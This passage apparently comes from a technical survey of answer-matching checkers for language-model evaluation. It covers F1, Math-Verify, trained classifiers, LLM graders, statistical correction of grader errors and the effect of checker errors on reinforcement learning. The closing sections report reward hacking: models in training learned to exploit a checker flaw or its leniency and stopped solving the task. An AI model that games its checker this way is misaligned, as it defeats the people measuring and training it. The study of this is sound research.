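A checker using F1 needs a threshold to mark an answer right or wrong, and its results depend heavily on which threshold its designers choose. On the ROPES answers, its marks differed from the human marks 303 times with a threshold of 0.3, 51 times with 0.5 and 100 times with 0.7. Finding the best threshold for a new test requires marking some of its answers by hand.

F1 doesn't measure how correct an answer is. Bulian and colleagues found many answers equivalent to the reference at every level of F1 above 0, and some non-equivalent ones at high levels, such as "June" where the reference was "every June". Swapping the candidate and reference also doesn't change F1, so F1 can't represent the one-way relation that Bulian and colleagues defined.

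### Symbolic comparison

The same mathematical answer can be written in many ways that share few characters. In one test problem from *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the reference answer is 2√2 and the model's answer is √8. Exact match rejects √8, but a program that does algebra can confirm that the two are equal.

Math-Verify, a widely used tool from Hugging Face, first searches the response for a final answer, giving priority to anything in a box, where mathematicians often put their results. It then converts the answer and the reference from typesetting code into expressions that an algebra program can manipulate. Finally, it compares the two expressions numerically and tries to simplify their difference to 0. By Richardson's theorem, this last step can't succeed on every pair of expressions.

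In practice, the first two steps cause most of the problems. *xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Math-Verify correctly marked 86.7% of answers to mathematics problems, but only 53.8% of answers to multiple-choice questions. It also notes that such tools often fail on badly formed typesetting code and on equivalent pairs as simple as "one hundred" and 100. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Math-Verify scored 45.9% on VerifyBench, a set of marked answers that includes text as well as mathematics.

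Equality can also be the wrong test. If a question asks for the expanded form of (x + 1)², the answer "(x + 1)²" equals the reference, x² + 2x + 1, but isn't expanded. Liu and colleagues instruct graders to reject an unsimplified answer if the question asks for simplification and to accept it otherwise. A symbolic checker that doesn't take the question as input can't apply this rule.

### A classifier trained on human ratings

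Bulian and colleagues made one of the first thorough attempts to learn answer matching from examples. They needed pairs of answers that differed in wording, so they divided SQuAD's training questions into five parts and trained five models, each on four of the parts. Each model then answered the questions in the part it hadn't trained on. Three other systems, including LUKE, which led the SQuAD rankings at the time, answered a separate set of questions. They discarded every answer that exactly matched a reference and collected 23,260 human ratings of the remaining 17,655 pairs.

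They used 9,090 of these pairs to train BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT is small by current standards and classifies text instead of writing it. The resulting classifier takes the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and produces a score between 0 and 1. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human ratings on 5,831 test pairs.

| Method | Agreement with human ratings |
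|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7% |
| BERTScore, which compares BERT's internal representations of the words | 70.3% |
| Token F1 with a threshold of 0.5 | 76.0% |
| Token F1 with the threshold that worked best on the training pairs | 82.9% |
| The trained classifier, altered to ignore which answer is the reference | 84.6% |
| The trained classifier | 89.7% |

Exact match's score of 54.7% doesn't measure its quality. The researchers had removed all the exact matches, so it rejects every pair, and its score is just the share of test pairs that raters judged not equivalent. Choosing a better threshold for F1 removes about half of its apparent disadvantage. The trained classifier is still clearly better, and it comes close to the 92% agreement between two human raters. The symmetric version scores five points lower, which suggests that the one-way definition matters in practice.

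### Whether the classifier shows that matching is easier

Bulian and colleagues conjectured that their classifier worked so well because matching answers is easier than answering questions. Their best evidence is a version of the classifier that was given only the two answers. On answers from one of the three systems, it agreed with the raters 89.3% of the time, compared with 90.7% when it also had the question. It could therefore mark answers nearly as well without the question, though no program can answer a question it hasn't been given. Adding the Wikipedia passage as well reduced agreement to 89.5%. The researchers estimate that only 2% or 3% of pairs require a close look at the passage, so the classifier had few examples to learn from.

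A direct comparison of error rates also favours matching, though by less. Human raters judged roughly 3 in 100 of LUKE's answers wrong. About 90% of its answers were exact matches, which need no classifier. On pairs made from the other 10%, the classifier was wrong about a tenth of the time, so a checker that combined exact match with the classifier would mark roughly 1 answer in 100 incorrectly. The classifier was also trained on far less data, 9,090 pairs compared with nearly 88,000 questions in SQuAD's training set.

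These results support the conjecture for SQuAD, where every answer is a short phrase from a passage that the system can read. They provide no evidence about computational complexity, and SQuAD's questions are not open-ended in the sense used here. The small benefit from seeing the question is also a result of SQuAD's format. For the mathematical answers above, however, a checker may need the question to know whether an unsimplified answer is acceptable.

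The ROPES answers show how narrow the success was. There the classifier disagreed with the human marks 702 times.

| Method | Disagreements on 1,688 ROPES answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 with a threshold of 0.5 | 51 | 3% |
| Exact match | 102 | 6% |
| Token F1 with a threshold of 0.3 | 303 | 18% |
| Bulian and colleagues' classifier | 702 | 42% |

Many ROPES questions ask which of two things is true, so wrong answers tend to be the opposite of the reference answer. The classifier accepted "less" as a match for "more", "Thursday" for "Wednesday" and "planet B" for "planet A". Li and colleagues suggest that the classifier fails when its internal representations of different answers are similar. Words such as "more" and "less" occur in similar sentences, so models that learn from text tend to represent them similarly.

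Anyone would find these comparisons easy, and exact match gets them right, so the failure is not evidence against the claim that matching is easy. But it does show that a program can do well on one test of matching without having learned to match answers in general.

### Rules from quiz competitions

Li and colleagues decided that a checker should follow explicit rules, and that quiz organisers had already written good ones. Judges at American school and university quiz tournaments, and on *Jeopardy!*, have to rule consistently on disputed answers because contestants complain if they don't. The researchers dropped the rules that apply only to people, such as those about pronunciation, and adapted the rest. The examples in the table come from *CFMatch*.

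| Rule | Question | Reference | Candidate | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept well-known alternative names | Who plays Red on *Orange Is the New Black*? | Kate Mulgrew | Katherine Maria Mulgrew | right |
| Require exact numbers unless the question allows approximation | How tall can a giraffe grow? | 16–20 feet | 18 feet | wrong |
| Accept less detail if the essential part remains | Who discovered penicillin? | Scottish physician Alexander Fleming | Alexander Fleming | right |
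| Accept more detail if it is true and contradicts nothing | When did Morales launch his policy in the eastern lowlands? | 2009 | August 3, 2009 | right |
| Don't treat shared words as proof of agreement | Which group has a higher likelihood of brain damage? | group A | group B | wrong |
| Reject irrelevant or inaccurate answers | Which came first, the first Super Bowl or the formation of the Premier League? | first Super Bowl | formation of the Premier League | wrong |
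| Accept correct answers that the key lacks | When did the Golden State Warriors win the NBA Championship? | 2015, 2017 | 2022 | right |

Two of these rules require more than matching an answer against the key, because the key has no information on whether the Warriors won in 2022 or whether Morales launched his policy on 3 August.

Li and colleagues wrote a few examples for each rule and had GPT-4 generate thousands more. When they checked a sample, GPT-4's most common mistake was being too lenient about numbers, such as treating "2010" as equivalent to "2008–2010". They used the examples to train CFMatch, which combines token F1 with a classifier that takes up less than a megabyte.

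Its successor, PEDANTS, first estimates the question's type (who, why, how, what, when, where or which) and which of the seven rules applies. It then uses logistic regression to combine these estimates with precision, recall, F1 and the words themselves, giving rare words more weight than common ones. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability.

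Two examples from Li and colleagues show why the first step helps. "Joseph Biden" against "Joe Biden" and "2021" against "Jan 20, 2021" both have an F1 of 0.5, so no single F1 threshold could accept one and reject the other. PEDANTS should apply the rule about names to "Who is the president of the US in 2023?" and accept "Joseph Biden". It should apply the rule about numbers to "When did Joe Biden become the president of the US?" and reject "2021".

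To test PEDANTS, the researchers hired people to mark 42,090 answers that didn't exactly match their references, and added answers that had already been marked, including 504 from *Jeopardy!* contestants. PEDANTS was more consistent across eight datasets than exact match or BERTScore, but only GPT-4 performed strongly on all of them. Human judges had also disagreed about some of the *Jeopardy!* answers. When the expected answer was "laparoscope", the show first ruled "endoscope" wrong but later accepted it.

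### A small classifier with more training data

In 2026, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues returned to the approach of Bulian and colleagues with about a hundred times as many examples. They collected answers from 36 models and had a larger language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, mark each one against its reference answer. Human evaluators agreed with 97.5% of its marks in a sample of 3,212. The team then used about a million marked answers to train a classifier with 210 million parameters, twice the size of Bulian and colleagues' 2022 classifier.

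The table shows how often three checkers agreed with Nemotron's marks. The first extracts the answer with a search pattern, then applies a rule suited to the task, such as Math-Verify for mathematics. The classifier was trained on other questions from MATH and HotpotQA, but on none from CoQA or TruthfulQA.

| Test | Search pattern and rules | Qwen-3 14B, a general language model | Small classifier |
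|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 73.3% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| HotpotQA (questions about passages) | 75.6% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 67.0% | 80.9% | 88.2% |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 92.5% | 98.9% | 98.6% |

The classifier takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor. Its results on CoQA and TruthfulQA suggest that a lack of varied training data explains much of the earlier classifier's failure on ROPES, though the researchers didn't test the new one on ROPES itself. The comparison somewhat favours the new classifier because the researchers trained it on Nemotron's marks and then scored it against them, so any mistakes it learned from Nemotron would count as correct.

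### Language models as matchers

The most flexible checker is a general language model with written instructions. Its prompt contains the question, the reference answer, the full response being graded and a list of allowed verdicts. It doesn't need a step to extract the final answer, and it can accept "one hundred" for 100 without a specific rule.

Many current benchmarks use a language model to compare each answer with a known one. OpenAI's SimpleQA has a ChatGPT model mark each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, which separates wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. Humanity's Last Exam used OpenAI's o3-mini as its grader. *CorpusQA* (2026), which tests questions about very large document collections, tells its grader to compare the two answers "without attempting to solve the original problem", explain its decision, and then write yes or no. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision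 of Humanity's Last Exam, also allows the verdict "uncertain" and treats verdicts as diagnostic signals instead of final marks.

The official grading prompt for FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of science problems, allows equivalent formulas, alternative names for a compound, and numbers that agree after rounding to one decimal place, such as 6.69 and 6.7. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), which reproduces the prompt, each model used it to grade its own answers. The paper acknowledges that a stronger external grader could change the scores.

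Small differences in the instructions can change the marks. Under one of the prompts that Liu and colleagues publish, numbers can differ by 1%, while under two others, they must match "when rounded appropriately". If the reference is 0.3, a candidate answer of 0.34 passes the rounding rule because it rounds to 0.3, but fails the 1% rule because it is 13% too high. Qwen2.5-72B marked 78.5% of the hard answers in VerifyBench correctly with Liu and colleagues' prompt, but about 63% with the benchmark's own.

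Prompts also differ in how they treat the reference. Liu and colleagues write in capital letters that "THE STANDARD ANSWER IS ALWAYS CORRECT". This addresses graders' tendency to override references they judge to be wrong, which Lee and colleagues measured. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has its grader accept a candidate that means the same as any of several references. The prompt in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also describes the reference as authoritative, but then instructs the grader to accept a response that "otherwise gives a valid answer to the problem". A grader could reasonably take this as permission to verify the answer for itself.

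Asking a model to reason before it marks an answer costs more and may not make it more accurate. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark 6,122 answers for $13.09, about a fifth of a cent each, and it was 96.4% accurate. Having it reason step by step first raised the cost to $20.15 and the accuracy to 97.0%. On a second set of answers, from tests and models chosen to be less familiar, reasoning slightly reduced its accuracy.

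### Models trained to match

At a fifth of a cent per answer, marking the millions of answers that a training run can produce is expensive. Several groups have therefore trained smaller language models for marking. They call these models "verifiers", but in the terms used here they are matchers, because they are given the reference answer.

Chen and colleagues trained a family of answer checkers, called xVerify, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They collected 191,600 responses from 19 language models to questions from 24 tests, and selected about 37,000 for training. GPT-4o marked each of these twice, using different prompts. People then checked the cases where the two marks differed, along with the harder mathematics problems. The researchers expanded the training set to 43,204 by rewriting answers in equivalent forms, such as changing 2700 to 2.7 × 10³ or "The answer is B" to "The most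 appropriate answer is B".

The xVerify models answer only "correct" or "incorrect". On the less familiar set of answers, all checked by people, the smallest model was right 95.5% of the time and GPT-4o 96.2%. The larger xVerify models scored up to 96.7%. Making the model 64 times bigger therefore raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, which fits Chandak and colleagues' finding that small models match answers nearly as well as large ones.

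Most answers are easy to mark, however, so a checker's average accuracy hides how well it marks the difficult ones. Liu and colleagues built the VerifierBench test entirely from difficult cases. They had three sizes of Qwen2.5 mark more than 1.3 million responses and discarded those on which all three agreed as too easy. DeepSeek-V3 then marked the rest several times with different prompts, and people marked those on which its verdicts still conflicted. Most of the disputed answers were wrong, which suggests that language models are more likely to accept wrong answers than to reject right ones. After removing duplicates and unsuitable questions, the researchers had 2,817 answers.

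| Matcher | Accuracy on VerifierBench, averaged over four subject areas |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 79.8% |
| xVerify, 8 billion | 80.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1% |
| CompassVerifier, 3 billion | 85.0% |
| CompassVerifier, 7 billion | 87.5% |
| CompassVerifier, 32 billion | 90.8% |

About 39% of the answers in VerifierBench are correct, so a checker that rejected every answer would be right roughly 61% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B did no better than that, but it was at a disadvantage because the cases were selected partly by where it disagreed with larger models in its family. GPT-4o's accuracy was 96% on Chen and colleagues' answers and 76% on VerifierBench. Neither figure shows how accurate it is in general at matching answers, because accuracy depends on how many difficult answers a test contains.

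CompassVerifier is Liu and colleagues' family of matchers. Of its 96,832 training examples, 54,420 came from the process that produced VerifierBench, 18,118 have rewritten formulas, and 24,294 are based on mistakes people found in earlier grading. One such mistake is missing that two intervals differ in whether they include their endpoints. Another is grading a response by its first answer when the model later corrected it.

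Long lists are hard to check for a different reason. In one VerifierBench question, the model had to put 17 words in alphabetical order and placed "octennial" before "ocean". The response contains every word in the reference, so a grader has to compare the lists item by item to find the error.

CompassVerifier has a third verdict, "invalid", for responses that stop in the middle, repeat endlessly or decline to answer, and for defective questions or references. Liu and colleagues consider this verdict important in training because a model might learn to exploit a grader that credits meaningless output.

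CompassVerifier leads on VerifierBench partly because it was trained on similar data. On the hard part of VerifyBench, which another group built, the largest CompassVerifier scored 89.7%, compared with 83.2% for the best xVerify models and 81.8% for DeepSeek-V3. CompassVerifier also kept working when the researchers changed the prompt, whereas xVerify stopped following the instructions.

Xu and colleagues at Salesforce trained a more general pair of graders, called FARE, on 2.5 million examples. The examples cover matching an answer to a reference, verifying an answer without one, choosing the better of two responses, finding errors in individual steps, and giving a score. For each example, the model being trained wrote four judgments. If any reached the right verdict, the researchers trained the model on one of those. They then repeated the process with the improved model and new examples.

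| Matcher | VerifyBench | Hard part of VerifyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 45.9% | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| FARE, 8 billion parameters | 93.2% | 78.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B, from which the larger FARE started | 92.0% | 83.6% |
| FARE, 20 billion | 95.0% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95.4% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 | 96.1% | 90.5% |

The larger FARE scored only 3.0 points higher than its base model on the full test and 1.5 points higher on the hard part. Most of its ability to match answers therefore came from general training, and larger general models did even better. Special training mainly helps get good marking from a model that needs little compute to run.

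Xu and colleagues stopped their graders from writing their own reference answers. They argue that writing one turns a "relatively easier evaluation task into a harder generation task".

### Combining the methods

An exact match is strong evidence that an answer is right, but a failure to match is weak evidence that it is wrong. A checker can therefore use several methods in sequence, with each one deciding only the cases it handles reliably and passing the rest to the next.

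Suppose the question is "What is the smaller prime factor of 2021?" and the reference is 43. The checker has four layers:

1. Exact match accepts a candidate that equals the reference after normalisation. It never rejects anything.
2. Numerical comparison acts only if the whole candidate is a single number. It accepts the number if it equals the reference and rejects it otherwise.
3. A small classifier accepts candidates that score above 0.95 and rejects those below 0.05.
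4. A language model decides everything else.

The table shows how five candidates might pass through them.

| Candidate | Exact match | Numerical comparison | Small classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43. | accepts | | | |
| 43.0 | undecided | accepts | | |
| 47 | undecided | rejects | | |
| forty-three | undecided | undecided | accepts | |
| It's 47. No, that's the larger one, so 43. | undecided | undecided | undecided | accepts |

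Only the last candidate needs the language model, which has to detect that the response corrects itself. If the first three layers settled 95% of 10,000 candidates, the language model would mark the other 500. At the price Chen and colleagues paid for GPT-4o, that would cost about $1 instead of $21 for all 10,000.

*AutoVerifier* builds a checker of this kind semi-automatically. It looks for mistakes that a checker makes repeatedly and writes a rule for each. A rule becomes code if a program can apply it exactly and it passes a test on earlier examples. Rules that require judgement go into the prompt of a language model, which handles the cases that the code doesn't. The system averaged 93.05% accuracy on four benchmarks, higher than the published results of the other matchers in its comparison. People can read and edit the rules, unlike a trained model's weights.

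The main weakness of a layered checker is that cases settled by an earlier layer never reach the later ones. If the first layer uses SQuAD's normalisation, it deletes the decimal point from the candidate "4.3" and accepts it when the known answer is 43. The language model would easily have caught this mistake, but it never receives the candidate. A classifier that confuses "more" with "less" could also accept wrong answers if it scored such pairs above the threshold. Designers can look for these errors by sending a random sample of the settled cases to the language model, or to a person, and comparing the marks.

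## How a checker's errors change the score

A checker that makes few mistakes can still rank two models in the wrong order, because it may make more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's.

Let p be a model's true accuracy, s the share of its correct answers that the checker accepts, and t the share of its wrong answers that the checker rejects. Out of all the answers, the checker rightly accepts a share sp and wrongly accepts a share (1 − t)(1 − p). The observed score is therefore

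q = sp + (1 − t)(1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives q = (s + t − 1)p + (1 − t), and solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

False rejections lower the score and false acceptances raise it. If a checker accepts a fraction s of right answers and rejects a fraction t of wrong ones, the two effects cancel when the model's true accuracy p equals (1 − t)/((1 − s) + (1 − t)). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a grader with s = 0.9 and t = 0.7, for which they cancel at p = 0.75. With this grader, a model that is right 30% of the time scores 48% and one that is right 95% of the time scores 87%, so a true gap of 65 points shrinks to 39.

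The gap shrinks by the factor s + t − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. The correction divides by J, so it becomes unstable when J is small. If s = 0.90 and t = 0.95, then J = 0.85, and an error of one point in q changes the corrected score by about 1.2 points. If s = 0.6 and t = 0.5, then J = 0.1, and the same error changes it by 10 points. When J is 0, the checker accepts wrong answers at the same rate as right ones, so its score contains no information about p. A checker that accepts every answer has J = 0, even if it looks accurate.

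### A reversed ranking

In this example, model A is better than model B, but the checker accepts fewer of its correct answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy, p | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Share of correct answers accepted, s | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Share of wrong answers rejected, t | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Correct answers accepted, as a share of all answers | 0.720 | 0.757 |
| Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers | 0.010 | 0.011 |
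| Observed score, q | 0.730 | 0.768 |

Model B appears almost four points better than Model A but is really two points worse. The checker grades 91% of A's answers and 97% of B's correctly, so neither figure would cause alarm. A's lead disappears once s for A falls below about 0.947. Adding more questions doesn't help, because it only makes the two misleading scores more precise.

If s and t were the same for both models, the checker would rank them correctly on a large enough test, since q rises with p whenever J is positive. But s and t often differ between models because models write in different styles. An exact-match checker accepts "43" but rejects "It's 43, because 43 × 47 = 2021", so it favours terse models. On mathematics problems, the search pattern that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested had an s below 0.4 for Llama-3 70B and at most about 0.8 for Qwen-3 32B, assuming it missed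 correct and wrong answers equally often.

A checker's settings also affect the score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit of four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers. The auditor rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms, and the configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which graders reversed the ranking of two models. On the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two model graders scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Both graders accepted about 75% of Gemma's correct answers but 98% of Qwen's. They had to judge each model's reasoning without a reference answer and made far more errors than a good matcher would, but a good matcher's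 errors can still reverse a smaller gap.

### Exact match and human judgment on SQuAD

Bulian and colleagues scored three systems on SQuAD in four ways. The systems were LUKE, which then ranked first on SQuAD; XLNet, which ranked second; and BiDAF, which was older.

| Scoring method | BiDAF | XLNet | LUKE | LUKE's lead over XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 71.6 | 88.6 | 89.8 | 1.16 |
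| Token F1 | 80.8 | 94.2 | 95.0 | 0.84 |
| Their trained classifier | 84.6 | 96.0 | 97.0 | 1.03 |
| Human judgment | 83.3 | 96.7 | 96.8 | 0.09 |

Exact-match scoring marks 11.4% of XLNet's answers as wrong, while human judges mark only 3.3% as wrong, so about 70% of XLNet's apparent mistakes were correct answers.

The raters saw only the answers that had failed exact match, so the human score counts every exact match as correct. This sets t to 1, and the formula reduces to q = sp. Dividing each exact-match score by the human score gives an s of 0.86 for BiDAF, 0.92 for XLNet and 0.93 for LUKE. The small difference in s between XLNet and LUKE accounts for nearly all of LUKE's lead in exact match. By human judgment, LUKE leads by 0.09 points, which is less than the margin of error of either score.

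The trained classifier comes much closer to the human scores, but it leaves LUKE's lead almost as large. It scores XLNet 0.7 points too low and LUKE 0.3 points too high. A checker with high average accuracy can therefore still compare two good systems unfairly.

The number of reference answers also affects s. SQuAD has up to six per question. Using only one lowered F1 scores by about 7.5 points and the classifier's scores by about 4.

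### Answer patterns at TREC

Researchers faced the same problem twenty years ago. From 1999, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a question-answering contest at TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference. Human assessors marked the entries and counted an answer as correct only if the system also named a document that supported it. After each contest, the organisers published search patterns for the correct answers and lists of supporting documents, both compiled from the entries. They meant these as a guide for developers, but researchers used them to score new systems.

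In *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation*, Lin (2005) tested whether such scores were reliable. A person found answers and supporting documents for the first 100 questions of the 2002 contest. This set should have scored close to 1, but automatic scoring gave it 0.53. The lists used for scoring had only about four documents per question, so they missed many that would have supported a correct answer.

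Lin then simulated how each contestant would have scored if it had entered too late to contribute to the lists. The best entry of 2003 fell from 0.649 to 0.446, which would have put it seventh. So s was higher for systems that had helped write the answer key.

Automatic scoring was no more reliable for comparing two latecomers with each other. Even with the complete lists, it reversed the official order of 192 of the 2,211 pairs of entries from 2002. Without the contributions of the two entries being compared, it reversed 230. In 48 of those 230 pairs, the official scores differed by more than 0.05, the gap the contest's organisers considered large enough for a confident conclusion.

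Some researchers ignored the documents and checked only the answers, which replaced false rejections with false acceptances. For example, "Jack Johnson" is the correct answer to "Who was the first black heavyweight champion?", but one document that mentions him doesn't support that answer. Lin estimated that ignoring the documents could inflate scores by as much as a third.

### How many answers to mark by hand

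Anyone can estimate s and t by having people mark a random sample of a model's answers. The share of correct answers that the checker accepted estimates s, and the share of wrong ones that it rejected estimates t. The people have to judge whether each answer is true, because they will miss mistakes in the answer key if they only compare answers with it.

To estimate s to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, the sample needs about

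n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / m²

correct answers. The same formula with t in place of s gives the number of wrong answers. The table assumes s = 0.90, t = 0.95 and a model that is right 80% of the time.

| Margin | Correct answers needed for s | Wrong answers needed for t | Random sample expected to contain both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 139 | 73 | 365 |
| ±3 points | 385 | 203 | 1,015 |
| ±2 points | 865 | 457 | 2,285 |
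| ±1 point | 3,458 | 1,825 | 9,125 |

The last column is large because only one answer in five is wrong. But for an accurate model, an error in t changes the corrected score less than an error in s. A small error e in s changes the score by about pe/J, and the same error in t changes it by about (1 − p)e/J. For model A, a three-point error changes the corrected score by 2.8 points if it is in s and by 0.7 if it is in t. A sample of about 480 answers is enough to estimate s to within 3 points, and it would usually be adequate for t as well.

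*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises collecting at least 30 human labels for each condition. That is a bare minimum, since 30 correct answers leave a margin of error of about 11 points on s. The paper also advises tuning the grader on different answers from those used in the audit. Otherwise, developers may adjust the grader until it handles the audited answers well, and the estimates of s and t will be too high.

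### Carrying the uncertainty into the score

A corrected score has three sources of uncertainty: the answers the checker marked, the estimate of s and the estimate of t. If the checker marks N answers, and a separate audit contains n₁ correct and n₀ wrong answers, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[q(1 − q)/N + p²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)²t(1 − t)/n₀] / (s + t − 1)²

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Lee, Zeng and colleagues add one accepted and one rejected answer to each half of the audit before estimating s and t. Without this adjustment, if a checker accepted all 30 correct answers in a small audit, the estimated uncertainty in s would be zero.

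Suppose the checker marks 2,000 of model A's answers and people mark another 500, of which 400 are correct.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Checker's score, uncorrected | 73.0% | ±1.9 points |
| Checker's score, corrected with s and t | 80.0% | ±3.7 points |
| The 500 human marks alone | 80.0% | ±3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 80.0% | ±3.2 points |

The uncorrected score has the narrowest margin of error, but its interval doesn't contain the true value. In simulations by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, intervals around uncorrected scores almost never contained the true accuracy, except at the few values where the two kinds of error canceled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

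Prediction-powered inference corrects the score without estimating s and t. It takes the checker's score on the 2,000 answers and adds the average difference between the human marks and the checker's marks on the other 500. People accept 80% of those 500 and the checker accepts 73%, so the method adds 7 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) works out when methods of this kind have lower variance than the correction that uses s and t.

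Lee, Zeng and colleagues prove that the older correction remains valid even when the audited answers are more or less accurate than the test answers, provided that s and t stay the same. Because s and t may differ between models, results from auditing the checker on one model may not be valid for others. In the example above, using an average s of 0.935 for both models would increase B's false lead from 3.8 points to 4.2.

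On Fiedler's biology questions, applying the s and t from Qwen's answers to both models increased Qwen's false lead to 33.0 points with one grader and 21.8 with the other. Auditing each model separately removed this bias, but J was only 0.09 for one grader on Gemma's answers, so the interval for the gap ran from −64 to +53 points. A refined form of prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. With a grader this poor, the sensible course is to find a better one or make no claim about which model is ahead.

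### Whether the checker saves any work

Since an audit needs human marks anyway, people could use those marks to measure the model directly, as in the third row of the table. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared the two approaches by having eight models mark one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, which gave 56 pairs. They assumed that machine marks were free and unlimited and that the audit had the best possible mix of correct and wrong answers. Even so, correcting the grader took fewer human marks than measuring the model directly in only 6 pairs, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

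Claude Sonnet 5 marked 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but accepting every answer would have been almost as accurate, because GPT-5.5 was right about 80.5% of the time. Correcting Claude Sonnet 5's scores would have taken four times as many human marks as marking the answers directly.

By the formula that Choi and colleagues use, if a matcher had s and t both at 0.98, scoring a model that is right 80% of the time would take fewer than a seventh as many human marks as direct marking. Even model A's less accurate checker is useful for comparing the two models. With unlimited machine marks and prediction-powered inference, estimating the gap between A and B to within 2 points takes about 1,150 human marks per model, compared with about 3,200 for direct marking.

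The audited answers must be a random sample. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) simulated graders that were biased, shared most of their errors, or all failed on the same 8% of cases. Because its intervals depend on random human audits, they remained valid with all of these graders. Grader quality affected only how many human marks the method needed.

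### When the checker supplies the reward

In reinforcement learning, a checker's errors change the model as well as the model's score. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model attempt each question several times. Each attempt gets a reward of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 otherwise. The method then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

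Suppose one of eight attempts at a hard question is correct. With an accurate checker, that attempt scores about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If the checker wrongly rejects the correct attempt, all eight rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. If it rejects the correct attempt and accepts a wrong one, the wrong attempt gets the +2.6 and the model becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

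On average, a correct attempt earns a reward of s and a wrong one earns 1 − t. The difference, s + t − 1, is J, so J also determines what the model learns. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed random errors mathematically and concluded that accuracy rises when J is positive, stays the same when J is 0 and falls when J is negative. When J is positive, errors slow learning but don't change the final result. Their experiments with a small model writing Python programs showed the predicted switch between falling and rising accuracy at J = 0.

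Other experiments show that some models tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi describe a run where researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, which the theory doesn't predict. False acceptances also seem to do more harm than false rejections at the same J. With J at 0.3, the Python model finished at 14.6% when most errors were false acceptances and 16.0% when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8% without errors.

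Real checkers make systematic errors, which a model can learn to avoid or exploit. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both cases by adding errors to a checker for sums with decimals. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models stopped using it and eventually did about as well as with an accurate checker. When the checker accepted answers that were merely close to the right number, the models learned to get close and then stopped improving. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all the attempts in a group earned the same reward.

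Some false acceptances were much more harmful. In one run, the model learned to exploit a flaw in the checker instead of solving the sums, so its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse can happen even if the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start. False acceptances that a model can't learn to produce do less damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on programming problems with incomplete tests. The survey's figures show that the training reward rose by about 8 points while accuracy on new problems hardly changed.

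For answer matching, the most common training error is probably a rule-based checker rejecting a correct answer. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by such a checker were correct. Using a small language model to recheck rejected responses raised the trained model's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. But a more accurate checker doesn't always help much. Replacing Math-Verify with xVerify, which is far more accurate on fixed sets of answers, improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

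These measurements come from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. One Qwen model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the model's earlier training data included many of the problems. Gains from bad rewards may therefore not carry over to other models or new questions.

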